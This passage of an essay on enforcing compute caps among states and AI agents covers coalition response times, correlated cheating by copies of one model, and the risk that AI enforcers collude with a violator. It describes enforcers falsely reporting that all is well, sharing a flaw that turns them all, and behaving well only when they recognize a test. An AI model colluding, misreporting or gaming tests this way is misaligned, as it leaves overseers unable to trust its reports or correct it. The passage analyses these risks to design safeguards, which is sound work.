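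The rising party could also limit its own growth. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states don't reassure their rivals this way more often, and notes that some states create demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programs to avoid war. A resource cap is the same kind of promise, but it reassures the rival only as long as the rival can check compliance in time to respond.

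Powell describes another reason to attack that doesn't depend on any shift in power. Guarding against a rival forever may take more resources than fighting one war to remove it. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower wondered whether the permanent expense of deterring the Soviet Union might eventually oblige the United States to start a war, though he did not start one. An agent that cares a great deal about the distant future could be more willing to attack because it would count all the resources that deterrence would use, even though such patience often makes cooperation easier.

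### Coalitions

More responders help a great deal if they act together. Suppose ten parties hold equal stocks under a cap, and one cheats and doubles its stock every week. If the others take a week to respond, the cheater has twice as much as any one of them but still less than the nine combined. It overtakes their combined stock only if they take a little more than three weeks.

But several parties may cheat together. The table shows how many of the ten would have to cheat to outweigh the others combined, if the others all start growing after the delay.

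| Total delay | Violators required |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 1 week | 4 |
| 2 weeks | 3 |
| 3 weeks | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 1 |

These figures assume that every compliant party joins in. Some may prefer to leave enforcement to others, as governments far from a violator have often done. Waiting for the last reluctant member could also help the violator more than the responders. If the violator's strength doubles every week, a one-week wait lets it double, while the last of nine responders adds only an eighth to the strength of the other eight. An agreement should therefore let a smaller group act without unanimous consent.

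AI agents may also not act independently of one another. If six of the ten parties rely on copies of the same model, a flaw or a persuasive argument that leads one copy to cheat may lead all six to cheat. Six cheating parties are enough to win without a head start. Inspectors should therefore count how many parties depend on each model, as well as how many chips each party owns.

When more parties are able to expand, there are also more potential threats. Ford discusses the fear that, in a disarmed world, countries would answer one another's rebuilding plans with their own until one crisis set off a "wildfire" of rearmament. Among AI agents, this kind of escalation could spread in hours. The agents could also organize the response that quickly, but only if they had already agreed whose evidence to accept.

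### What if the AI enforcers side with the violator?

If a breakout is too fast for people to follow, they will have to rely on AI systems to detect it and perhaps stop it. A violator might hack these enforcers or persuade them to help, or the enforcers might share its goals. They could then keep reporting that all was well until the breakout was over.

An enforcer that can shut down a violator's chips within an hour may be able to do the same to everyone else's. If it sided with the violator, the violator could gain a decisive lead without growing. Governments should therefore limit how many chips one enforcer can stop, and keep a way to restart them that no enforcer controls.

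Using several enforcers helps if they can fail separately. Suppose there are three, each with a 10 percent chance of siding with the violator, and any one of them can stop the violator alone. If the chances are independent, all three fail once in a thousand cases. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw makes them all side with the violator, the risk is at least 5 percent however many copies the governments add. Enforcers from different developers, trained differently and run on separate hardware, would probably share fewer flaws.

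Chips that stop unless they receive a new license are safer than an alarm when an enforcer wants to help a violator. The enforcer can fail to raise an alarm, but it can't keep the chips running if a person or another enforcer also has to sign each license. The people who sign still need evidence that doesn't come from the enforcers, such as power meters they can read themselves. They could also stage mock violations to see which enforcers report them, though an enforcer that recognizes a test might behave well only during tests.

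All these checks take human time. An inspector may need days to visit a site and weeks to find out why two enforcers disagree. If breakout takes a week, people can set the rules beforehand and investigate afterward, but they can't check the enforcers' work before the breakout is over. To do that, they would need a cap low enough that breakout takes several months.
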